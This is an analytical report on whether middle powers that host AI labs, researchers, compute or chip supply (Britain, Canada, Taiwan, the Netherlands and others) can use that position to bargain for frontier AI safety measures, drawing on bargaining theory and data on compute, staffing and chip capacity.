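# The bargaining power of middle powers over AI safety: evidence from countries that host AI labs, talent and chip supply

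## Which countries host AI labs, talent and chip supply, and what leverage means

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies depend on other countries. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, most of those chips come from Taiwan, and a good part of the research comes from people in places like London, Montreal and Tel Aviv. These host states, often called middle powers, share the risks of frontier models with everyone else. Having something that developers need may help them bargain for higher safety standards, but it does not guarantee them a say in how the industry runs.

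Google DeepMind is the clearest example. The laboratory is based in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the laboratory's co-founder moved from chief executive to chairman that August. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and now answers to Google's chief executive. He had already moved to California, where Google was gathering its AI leadership, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to the company's lobbyists. Some employees feared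 that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. An owner needs no government's consent for a reorganisation like this, and Britain had no formal way to object.

### Five host countries and the Dutch comparison

The United Kingdom matters because it hosts DeepMind. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, calls DeepMind the only leading Western frontier lab outside the US. The British government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, though any state with money and good engineers could set up a similar body.

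Canada's asset is research talent. RUSI cites three institutes (Mila in Montreal, Vector in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton) and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's models.

Israel also matters for its researchers and engineers, many of whom work in the local labs of American chip and software firms. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht adds a less obvious asset: new and privileged sources of data.

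Singapore is a trading and testing hub that both American and Chinese firms trust enough to use. Its government concentrates on training people and on AI applications in finance and urban planning. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes it as a country that must manage its dependence on others for data and computing.

Taiwan makes the chips. One company, TSMC, produces most of the world's advanced processors, including those on which American developers train their models.

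The Netherlands, the usual comparison, is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Dutch government has negotiated with the US government over who may buy them, which provides a record of how a small state with a vital asset acted under pressure.

### Five senses of hosting

A host country is a state where an AI laboratory, its researchers, its computing or a vital part of its chip supply is located, regardless of ownership. Each of these gives the government a different kind of leverage.

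- **Legal seat.** Courts and regulators can address orders directly to a company registered in their country.
- **Ownership.** Owners appoint the managers, set the budget and can move the work. A government's best chance to influence this comes before a sale, which is why Chatham House recommends review bodies with the power to block foreign purchases of strategic AI assets. Britain passed its dedicated screening law in 2021, seven years after Google bought DeepMind.
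- **Staff.** A government can attract researchers with visas and funding but cannot make them stay.
- **Compute.** Whoever governs the land under a data centre controls its building permits and its connection to the grid, and can send inspectors.
- **Supply of parts.** A state can refuse to license the export of a chip or a machine.

DeepMind is headquartered in London, and its owner, Alphabet, is in California. DeepMind's staff work in both places, and its computing runs wherever Alphabet builds data centres. Google's own AI chips are made in Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines.

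Staff can also leave a laboratory or the country that hosts it. The Straits Times named one senior DeepMind engineer who had moved from Britain to California and an executive who planned to leave for CuspAI, a London start-up. The executive would leave Alphabet but stay in Britain, so a country may keep its talent while its leverage over the laboratory weakens.

Much of the disagreement about who "has" AI arises because writers count different things, so claims that seem to conflict can both be right. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) assigns all fifty of the top-ranked models to the United States and China, which presumably means crediting Gemini to its American owner. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts people instead and places most of the world's top researchers outside those two countries.

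### What a middle power is

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, list the usual criteria: material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have narrowed the term in different ways. Leicht uses it for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Chatham House applies it to countries that cannot compete with those two in the AI race but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. A rich state with no interest in AI policy would fall outside the Chatham House definition.

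Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough of a market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others deploy frontier models. They based the definition on a jurisdiction's place in the industry rather than its wealth because a wealth test would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the strictest rules for developers in the sample. A jurisdiction qualifies if, by 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to published outside estimates. This is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but with less computing than that. The United Kingdom,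 Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are all in the sample, while the Netherlands is included only through European Union law.

Britain fits this definition awkwardly. It belongs on the list if Gemini's developer is Google, of Mountain View, since Britain then hosts no frontier developer, but probably not if the developer is DeepMind, of London. RUSI calls Britain a middle power while describing DeepMind as a frontier lab based there. Schwab and colleagues also write that each of their jurisdictions must govern models made by companies it "cannot license or tax". That is too strong for Britain, since Parliament can tax a London company and could require it to hold a licence. Their underlying criterion, whether a state can regulate at the point where a model acquires its capabilities, works better. With Gemini's leadership now in California, Britain is less well placed to do that than it was a few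 years ago.

Two competing terms reflect different theories of where middle powers get their influence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) uses "bridge powers" for countries that would pool data and research and act as trusted brokers for industries that need reliable AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses "technological swing states" for countries whose leverage comes from dealing with both Washington and Beijing while belonging to neither. The swing-state idea suits Singapore better than Britain, because a state that rules out turning elsewhere gives up most of that leverage. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but added that it should not be seen as weakening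 the "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

All the countries above are middle powers in the broad sense of advanced or regionally important states other than the United States and China. What each one hosts is a better guide to its bargaining power than the label.

### From chip machine to released model

Making a frontier model starts with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with ultraviolet light. Several firms make the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but only ASML makes the newer extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones. The Dutch government can block ASML's exports by refusing a licence. The American government can also block them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software.

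Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips with specialised software, and factories, mainly in Taiwan, manufacture them. Taipei and Washington can both restrict where the chips go. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, describes lithography and design software as stages with a single supplier. A chokepoint is a part of the chain with few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy way round. The paper also repeats the standard explanation that regulators care so much about computing hardware because they can detect it, count it and keep it from particular buyers, and because very few firms make it, none of which is true of algorithms or researchers' knowledge.

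Data-centre operators then install the chips, often by the tens of thousands, and connect them to power and cooling. The local government can refuse planning permission or a grid connection, and can restrict which foreign customers rent the computing power.

The developer then trains the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Schwab and colleagues stress that this stage determines what the model can do, and that every product others build on it inherits the result. A state with authority over the developer could require a risk assessment or set security rules for the finished model.

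Before release, the developer tests the model and may let outsiders test it too. AISI does outside testing under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A government could make this testing compulsory, or forbid release until the developer fixes what the testers find. After release, when customers use the model through an app or a cloud service, governments everywhere can regulate its use and decide what their agencies buy.

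Most host countries control something near the start of this chain, while developers make most of their safety decisions near the end. Taiwan could stop a shipment of chips, but that would not make any model safer. To obtain a safeguard, Taiwan would have to attach a condition to the chips and convince the buyer that it would withhold them otherwise. It would also have to consider what it needs from others, since, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) puts it, "control over one bottleneck does not eliminate dependence elsewhere." The same work notes that restrictions hurt buyers immediately, because they cannot qualify new suppliers quickly, but over the years push them to stockpile and find substitutes.

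### Leverage over whom, and for what

Leverage is the ability to change what another government or a company decides because the other side would lose something by refusing. It differs from persuasion and goodwill. A host country might use it to influence a company, the US government or an international standard.

A company can lose customers, staff or legal permission to operate, and it can grant a safety concession directly. The US government can lose cooperation on export controls or access to a supplier, but it often has something other than safety to offer in return. In Leicht's plan, middle powers use their bottlenecks to obtain computing supply, access to models and military protection. Chatham House likewise suggests trading specialised capabilities to frontier companies for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. These are sensible aims, but a state could achieve all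 of them without changing any safety tests. International standards are slower to take effect, because they change nothing until developers adopt them or a legislature makes them binding. Governments can shape standards by hosting the meetings or supplying the methods, as Britain meant to do when it promised, according to Reuters, to publish best practice on evaluating models for a July 2026 meeting of security institutes.

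Safety leverage is leverage that changes how developers test, secure, report on or release their models. It would be evidence of such leverage if an outside body tested a model it would not otherwise have seen, or if a developer delayed a release, changed a safeguard or accepted a duty it could not drop at will. In each case, the developer must have acted at least partly because it stood to lose something by refusing. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. Whether that was leverage depends on what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing, since a company may simply welcome skilled testers.

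Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard the scoring can be. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that included public transparency. It had also given earlier Gemini models to the British institute (Fortune, 2025). PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a campaign group's timeline, records that Google opened the new model to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety testing. Google later said that the institute had received the model, but only after its release. By August, sixty British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Although the laboratory has its headquarters in the same city as the institute, the institute got the model too late for its findings to delay the launch.

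Several kinds of evidence bear on whether host countries can do better, though most of it was gathered for other purposes. Bargaining theory can predict which side should give way if we know what each side stands to lose. Inventories of chips, laboratories and researchers show what a country has, but not what it could withhold without too much harm to itself. The Dutch-American talks and the export controls affecting Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are examples of real bargaining, nearly all of it about trade. When Anthropic suspended its most advanced models in June 2026, governments learned how exposed they were to a decision made in Washington. The work of the safety institutes deals most directly with safety, but it depends on voluntary agreements whose terms are partly confidential. Statutes and summit declarations show what governments have written down, which may differ from what developers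 do. Scenario studies examine joint action that host countries have not yet tried, so their results depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

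## What bargaining theory predicts for a small state with a vital asset

The idea that ordinary trade can give one country power over another goes back at least to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). One of his cases was Nazi Germany's trade with the small economies of eastern Europe. Both sides gained from it, but the small countries would have struggled to replace Germany as a customer, while Germany could have managed without any one of them. They therefore had reason to stay on good terms with Germany. Hirschman thought such trade created influence whether or not anyone had planned it.

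He also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to stock up on what it might need in a conflict and favours reliable trading partners. In a commentary on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the same behaviour in today's stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. If a host country uses its influence too openly, its customers can respond in the same way.

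In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), their general theory of unequal dependence, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye separated a country's sensitivity, which is how much a disruption hurts before the country can react, from its vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts after the country has adjusted. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts how Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. A buyer of AI chips might likewise be very sensitive to a cut-off this year but not very vulnerable to one in ten years' time, in which case the host country would have bargaining power only until the buyer adjusted.

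### Who sets the terms

Susan Strange, a British political economist, thought that accounts like these missed structural power, which she considered the more important kind. In *Power in The World Economy*, a chapter of her 1988 book *States and Markets*, she distinguished it from "relational power", the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not. Germany had relational power over neutral Sweden in 1940, when it got Sweden to let German troops cross its territory. Structural power is the ability to shape the system in which everyone else has to operate, and Strange traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. A state or company with structural power can change the options open to others, and the drawbacks of each option, without appearing to pressure anyone.

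Her oil example fits the AI supply chain fairly well. In the 1950s and 1960s the oil states had the oil, but the big companies knew how to find and sell it. The companies offered royalties so large compared with the governments' other income that the governments could hardly refuse. Bargaining power began to shift toward the producing states once they learned the business themselves.

Strange (1988), in *The future of the American empire*, argued that a factory's location matters less than the location of the people who decide what it makes, and that an American firm can direct production it does not own by granting or refusing a licence. If she was right, Britain lost more when Gemini's leadership moved to California than a count of DeepMind's London staff would suggest. Strange was disputing the view that American power was in decline, and she asserted much of her argument without testing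 it. For instance, she wrote that Washington could direct American companies in Japan far more easily than Tokyo could direct Japanese companies in the United States, but gave no cases.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how a state uses its place in a network to pressure others. Farrell and Newman argue that lopsided networks tend to become more lopsided as new connections form, whereas Keohane and Nye had expected them to even out. Businesses join the network that already has the most members, because it is cheaper and more useful, until most traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can then collect information from whatever passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

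A state can use a hub on its territory as leverage only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to give the orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies together had the authority and institutions to read SWIFT's records and to cut countries off, but only while they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it could not cut another country out because it had no domestic institution that could order companies to do so.

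A government that hosts an AI laboratory could be able to demand information or to cut someone off. If it wants safer models, the power to demand information may be more useful, since it first has to know what a model can do. Britain has DeepMind's headquarters but relies on agreements with developers for its testing. On Farrell and Newman's account, Britain has the hub but lacks the institution it would need to give orders.

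Farrell and Newman doubt that many countries can use economic networks as leverage in this way. They name the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China as the ones that benefit, and allow that others may be able to cause disruption. This forecast is discouraging for a small host country, but it has not been well tested. Both of their main cases concern American power, and they present these cases as a check on whether the argument is plausible. They do mention an older, non-American precedent for the chokepoint effect. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications on which world trade depended, and it planned to use this against its enemies. Germany responded by working on wireless.

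### Splitting the surplus

None of these writers gives a way to calculate who gets what. The usual tool for that is the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash. Two parties can create some surplus by dealing with each other, and each has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. If both sides value each extra unit of money equally, it comes down to a simple rule:

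host's share = host's fallback + ½ × (surplus − host's fallback − partner's fallback)

In an invented example, a host country makes a vital part that a partner needs, and their trade is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the host would get 10 by selling to less eager customers, and the partner would get 40 by making do with older equipment. That leaves 50 to divide. If they split it equally, the host gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the partner gets 40 + 25 = 65.

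If the partner builds its own factories, its fallback rises to 60. That leaves 30 to divide, so the host gets 10 + 15 = 25 and the partner gets 75. The host loses 10 even if its part is as good as before and the partner still buys all of it, because the partner now has a better fallback.

The rule can also favour the host. If finding better alternative customers raised the host's fallback from 10 to 30, while the partner's stayed at 40, the host's share would rise from 35 to 45. The idea of "technological swing states" rests on this arithmetic.

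An even split of the remainder assumes that both sides are equally patient. If delay hurts the host twice as much as it hurts the partner, then in standard models the host gets only a third of the 50, and its total falls from 35 to about 27. But an AI developer in a close race with its rivals may be in a great hurry even if it is rich and has good alternatives. The host would then do better than the fallbacks alone suggest.

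### Why dependence does not buy political concessions

The example so far is about money, but a host country that wants safer AI is asking for a political concession. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner used bargaining theory to check the claims of Hirschman and of Keohane and Nye. He concluded that unequal dependence does not by itself give the less dependent side political influence, because that side already gets its advantage in the terms of trade. If it also wants a political concession, it has to give up some of the money, and it will do so only if both sides end up better off than they would by bargaining over money alone.

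Suppose the host that gets 35 would also like the partner to let an outside body test each new AI model before release. Testing would cost the partner 8 and is worth 12 to the host, so adding it to the deal creates 4 of extra value. The host accepts 10 less in money in return, which leaves each side 2 better off.

| Partner's fallback | Deal | Host's money | Host's total | Partner's money | Partner's total |
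|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Money only | 35 | 35 | 65 | 65 |
| 40 | Money and test | 25 | 37 | 75 | 67 |
| 60 | Money only | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 60 | Money and test | 15 | 27 | 85 | 77 |

The host gives up 10 for the test whether its position is strong or weak, though a weak host has less to give up. A swap can help both sides only if the host values the concession more than the partner minds giving it. If the test were worth only 5 to the host, no swap would help both sides, however badly the partner needed the part.

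This result rests on few assumptions. As Wagner points out, it does not need Nash's rule, only that the two sides never settle for a deal when another would suit both of them better. It is also less gloomy for host countries than it first looks, since it means that a government can buy safety concessions if it is willing to pay for them. The government may even have money to spend, because a supplier that charges less than its customers would pay has unused bargaining power. ASML, for example, could charge much higher margins than it does, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*.

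"The host" in the table combines two actors, the company that collects the money and the government that wants the test. To make the swap, a government would have to persuade its most valuable company to accept worse terms for a public goal, or compensate it.

### Threats that the other side does not believe

A government might hope to avoid paying by threatening to stop supplying the other side unless it accepts the test. *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on chokepoints, notes that states use their power over the supply chain through export licences rather than prices. Refusing a licence can do a great deal of damage, but whether the threat works depends on what the other side expects to happen after it rejects the test.

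Suppose the target would lose 12 units of value by accepting the demand and 60 if the host cut off the supply. Let *p* be the target's estimate of the chance that the host carries out the threat. The target gives in only if *p* × 60 is greater than 12, so it has to think the chance is better than one in five. If it puts the chance at one in ten, it expects to lose 6 by refusing, half of what it would lose by complying, so it refuses.

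The host's own costs explain why the target might put the chance so low. Suppose stopping supply would lose the host 25 in sales and bring retaliation worth another 30. Once the target has refused, the host loses 55 if it carries out the threat and nothing if it quietly drops the matter. The target can work this out too. If it expects the host to do whatever is best for itself at that point, *p* is close to zero, and it makes no difference that the cut-off would cost the target five times as much as complying.

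A dominant state can retaliate outside the industry in dispute. *Artificial Intelligence* cites recent formal models in which such a state coordinates its threats across several economic relationships. A small country that sells chips to the United States may also rely on it for software, finance and defence. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that contain American technology, and Dylan describes a Dutch cut-off as mutually assured destruction at best.

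One way to make a threat more believable is to build a reputation for carrying threats out. A government that expects to make many demands may carry out a threat at a loss so that others take its later threats seriously. In the example, this makes sense only if being believed in future is worth more than 55. A great power with disputes all over the world can justify the loss more easily than a small state with one asset and one big customer.

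A government can also commit itself by law. If a statute bars exports to any developer that has not let outsiders test its models, the minister has no decision to make after a refusal, so the target can't count on the minister backing down. An ordinary licensing system is a weaker commitment, because officials decide case by case and the target can lobby them. Laws can be repealed, but Farrell and Newman observe that domestic institutions are slow and hard to change, which would make the commitment more credible. The danger is that the law also binds the government when it would rather make an exception.

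Joining with other suppliers helps in two ways, since the members share the retaliation and the target has fewer places to turn.

A host could also make a smaller threat, such as delaying one shipment. The target might lose 15 and the host only 3, with little retaliation, so the host might really do it. But the target would still lose 12 by complying, so it gives in only if it thinks the chance of a delay is above 80%. Small threats are easier to believe, but the target also has to be more certain of them before it gives in, because it loses less if the host follows through.

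### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan proposes three conditions that a middle power must meet before control of a chokepoint gives it real leverage over a leading power:

1. The leading power cannot easily find a substitute for the asset.
2. Losing the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough to matter, whether the leading power strikes back within the same supply chain or somewhere else, such as finance or security.

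He drew them from a single negotiation, between the Dutch and American governments over chip-making machines, but they fit the theory fairly well. The partner has a poor fallback if it lacks substitutes for the asset, and the small state's threats are believable if that state can withstand escalation.

The condition about relative cost is harder to defend. In the example above, the target compares its expected loss from a cut-off with its loss from doing what the host asks, not with the host's loss. Suppose the target would lose 20 from a cut-off and the host 30, but the target would lose only 2 by complying. If a law obliges the host to carry out its threat, the target should give in, even though a cut-off would hurt the host more. The host's own losses matter because they affect whether others believe its threat, and a government can partly make up for high losses by committing itself in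 advance. The condition is therefore better treated as a rule of thumb for large demands. It is probably too strict for small ones, such as a few weeks of outside testing.

The third condition looks like the main obstacle. A country with a perfect monopoly can still fail to meet it, and improving its chips or machines will not help.

### Why safety is harder to ask for than money

If a host country bargains for a better price or guaranteed access to models, it keeps what it wins. But if it bargains for safer models, most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, so everyone would rather someone else provided it.

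In the testing example, suppose that outside tests are worth 200 to the world because they make a serious accident less likely, and that the host country has 3% of the world's stake in avoiding one. The tests are then worth 6 to the host, rather than 12. They still cost the partner 8, so the host would have to give up at least 8 to get something worth 6 to itself. It will sensibly ask for money instead, and the world will go without tests worth 200 that would have cost 8. Two such hosts would together value the tests at 12, enough to cover the partner's cost, but each would prefer that the other pay.

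*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that the states controlling the chip supply could use it to discourage unsafe and insecure AI development, for example by denying advanced chips to "compute havens". This may well be feasible, but the plan has the supplying states acting together to put pressure on third countries that want chips. Taiwan or the Netherlands would find it much harder to get the United States to regulate its own developers.

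Several things make safety measures easier for a host country to ask for. A test before release probably costs a developer far less than losing a supplier. The host may also benefit, for example by gaining trained experts or early warning of a weakness that would affect its banks. The tests would make Americans safer too, and if the American government counted that benefit, it might want them without being asked. If it doesn't want them, it may think the risk is smaller than the host does. In that case, good evidence about what models can do might achieve more than a threat, and a small country can produce that evidence.

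Even after a host country wins a safety promise from a developer, the promise is hard to enforce. A government can check whether a payment or shipment has arrived more easily than whether a developer tested a model thoroughly or gave the testers enough time. A chip supplier delivers long before any testing starts, so it keeps some leverage over the developer only if the developer expects to buy more chips.

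### Where the theory runs out

All of these calculations depend on what each side could do without a deal, and both sides have good reason to misstate that. A host will exaggerate how well it could do without its partner, and the partner will exaggerate how soon its own factories will open. Wagner's model assumes that both sides know everything relevant, though he acknowledges that real haggling happens largely because they don't.

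His model also has only two parties. He argues that unequal dependence should matter most in this setting, so adding more countries would weaken its effect further. Farrell and Newman's account implies the opposite, since a hub is powerful because so many others are connected to it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a hub may give a state great power to do harm and still leave it having to offer something in return for concessions. But neither work establishes how a small supplier would fare among several large buyers.

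A government may also not value trade the way a market does. Wagner expects the influence of domestic producers to distort its judgement. He adds that when supplies are interrupted, as with oil, a foreign supplier may have more bargaining power than its market position suggests, especially if the goods are rationed rather than sold to the highest bidder. If supplies of advanced chips were interrupted in this way, Taiwan would have more bargaining power than its sales figures suggest.

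The hardest problem is interpreting the absence of cut-offs and public quarrels. If both sides know that a threat is serious, the target gives in early and the host never has to carry it out. The public record looks the same if both know that the threat is empty, because the host never makes it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to find out what the target's officials feared when they made their decision, and published statements rarely include that.

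## Measuring what each host country controls

Researchers can seldom find out what officials on the other side of a negotiation feared, but they can count chips, factories and staff. These counts are useful if researchers also ask who could withhold those resources.

### British computing: 4% hosted, 0.1% controlled

In July 2026, Oxford researchers told British MPs that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1% (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament…*, 2026). If both estimates are right, Britain controls about a fortieth of the capacity it hosts. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, explained that foreign cloud providers own most of this capacity and run it through a "control plane", which is broadly the software an operator uses to assign machines to customers, decide who may log in, and start or stop their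 work. An American company could use it to lock every British customer out of a British data centre without touching the servers.

The announcement gives no formal definition of sovereign control and no method, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a data centre counts as controlled if a British firm runs it on American chips. The 0.1% is presumably mostly publicly funded supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. The conclusion would hold even if the true share were five times as large, because 0.5% is still only an eighth of what Britain hosts.

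*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, counts more carefully by separating three levels: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own it, and the nationality of the companies that supply its chips. Britain does fairly well on the first level. Only 33 countries have AI data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, an article about the same research. Britain does badly on the second level, and almost every country does badly on the third, because a single American company, Nvidia, supplies nearly all the chips. The third level also leaves out Taiwan's main asset, chip manufacturing, because a chip that Nvidia designed and TSMC made counts as American.

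Other countries, like Britain, host computing that foreign companies run. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) list 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched for projects country by country with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand, and recorded who operated each one. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. Companies from the host country accounted for 11% of investment across all projects and 19% across those with a reported AI use.

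The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so these figures are already dated, and they include planned projects that may never open. They also use investment as a proxy for computing power, which overstates capacity wherever land and construction are expensive. The largest gap is that 36% of the investment has no identified operator. The American share would be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators were American, to 84%, if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, it was 75%.

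An operator's nationality matters because governments can give orders to their own companies even when those companies operate abroad. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the 2018 US CLOUD Act lets the American government require American companies to hand over data they hold in other countries. The eight largest cloud companies in the third quarter of 2025 were all American or Chinese. Some American providers now sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe, with guarantees about where they keep customers' data. Those guarantees address location, the first of the three levels, but don't change the second, the operator's nationality.

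The country where a data centre stands has a legal claim over it too. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim authority over the same site, and that a claim gives a government control only if it has enforcement power, the company's cooperation or an international agreement. They also describe how operators could help with safety by recording how developers use their computing power and checking developers' promises about that use. Britain could ask for such records from data centres on its territory, but a developer that disliked the request could train its next model abroad, where 96% of the world's capacity is located by the Oxford estimate.

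The share of computing capacity that Britain hosts may well rise, because CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, expects the country's capacity to increase sharply. The share that Britain controls will rise only if British organisations run the new sites.

### DeepMind and the other London offices

Britain has a much larger share of AI researchers than of computing, though estimates of DeepMind's size vary. In February 2026, City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* put DeepMind's British staff at around 2,000. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a union's request for recognition would cover around 1,000 staff connected with the London office. By December the figure was 1,200, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The gap probably reflects who was counted rather than large changes in staffing. A union counts the people it would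 bargain for, which may leave out managers and staff at other sites, so 2,000 is the better measure of what Britain hosts.

Alphabet employs all of them. Chatham House calls the 2014 sale of DeepMind to Google, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss. That is fair as regards ownership, but it is unclear what Britain would have now if it had blocked the sale. The Bennett School (2025), a public-policy school at Cambridge, describes a "DeepMind pattern" in which British research has to find a foreign buyer because the country lacks the infrastructure to bring it to market. The Straits Times reported that Google has pledged to spend as much as $205 billion on AI in 2026. An independent DeepMind could hardly have raised that much money in Britain, so it might have stayed British but fallen well behind the frontier.

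Authority within Google has moved from London to California faster than its staff. Oversight of Gemini left London within a year with Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new head and the only one of the model's joint leaders still at Google, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). Yet *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026) describes Google's plan, announced in November, to buy another building in King's Cross, the London district where DeepMind has its offices. Google would be unlikely to buy property in London if it meant to leave soon, so the plan suggests that many of the researchers will stay, but they will work on a model whose leaders are in California.

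Other American laboratories are expanding in London from a much smaller base. OpenAI had around 30 researchers there in February 2026, and City AM reported that they would "own key components" of its frontier research, including work on developing models safely. In April the company employed about 200 people in the city in all roles and had taken an office for 544, due to open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Anthropic had more than 200 London staff that month, including 60 AI researchers, and was opening an office for around 800, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Even if both companies filled every seat, they would together employ about 1,340 people in London, fewer than DeepMind has in Britain today.

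OpenAI leased its new London office within days of pausing Stargate UK, its main British data-centre project. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* attributes the pause to high energy costs and regulatory hurdles. So the company wanted British researchers enough to commit to an office, but could put its computing elsewhere when British terms did not suit it. This is a small example of why a government might find it easier to keep an office than to set conditions on a data centre.

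Staff can also use their value to an employer to pursue their own goals. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's union supporters want the right to refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on certain projects, particularly military technology that automates killing. If they win it, British employees will have limited the work an American company can require of them. The union would hold that leverage rather than the British government, and its supporters' main concern is how customers use the models, not how the company tests them.

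### Taiwan's share, and what has moved to Arizona

The familiar claim that Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips is out of date. It comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, which estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for chips below 10 nanometres in 2019. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.) Their 2024 report put Taiwan's share at 69% in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. It forecast that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032, while that of the United States would rise from zero to 28%.

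A more recent but different measure is TSMC's share of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking, which the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce estimated at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025. This share includes revenue from older chips and from TSMC's factories abroad, and it leaves out companies that make chips only for themselves. Taiwan's position in AI processors is stronger than 70% suggests, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have all relied on TSMC for their main AI chips.

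TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona factory in late 2024, about four and a half years after announcing it. The factory started with a 4-nanometre process, a generation behind the company's best at the time. In April 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips would be in Arizona once its planned complex of factories there was finished.

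Advanced packaging has been slower to move to the United States. In this step, a factory joins a processor to stacks of fast memory so that the two can exchange data quickly enough for AI. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in Arizona, but it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona. Until such plants operate at scale, an interruption in Taiwan could stop the delivery of chips already made in the United States.

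Taiwan's control of TSMC also has limits. Foreign investors hold most of the company's shares, and a Taiwanese government fund holds roughly 6%. The government's power comes mostly from the factories' location and its right to license exports. Taiwan has more independence in computing than most hosts. It was one of four places where Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion of data-centre projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, although some of those projects may have American operators whom nobody had named yet.

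### Canada's researchers and Cohere

Canada's main asset, its AI talent, is the hardest to count. In April 2024, the Canadian government claimed that Canada had a tenth of the world's "top-tier" AI researchers. That figure depends heavily on who qualifies as top-tier, and it is now more than two years old. It also includes people who work in Canada for foreign companies, whose research Canada cannot direct.

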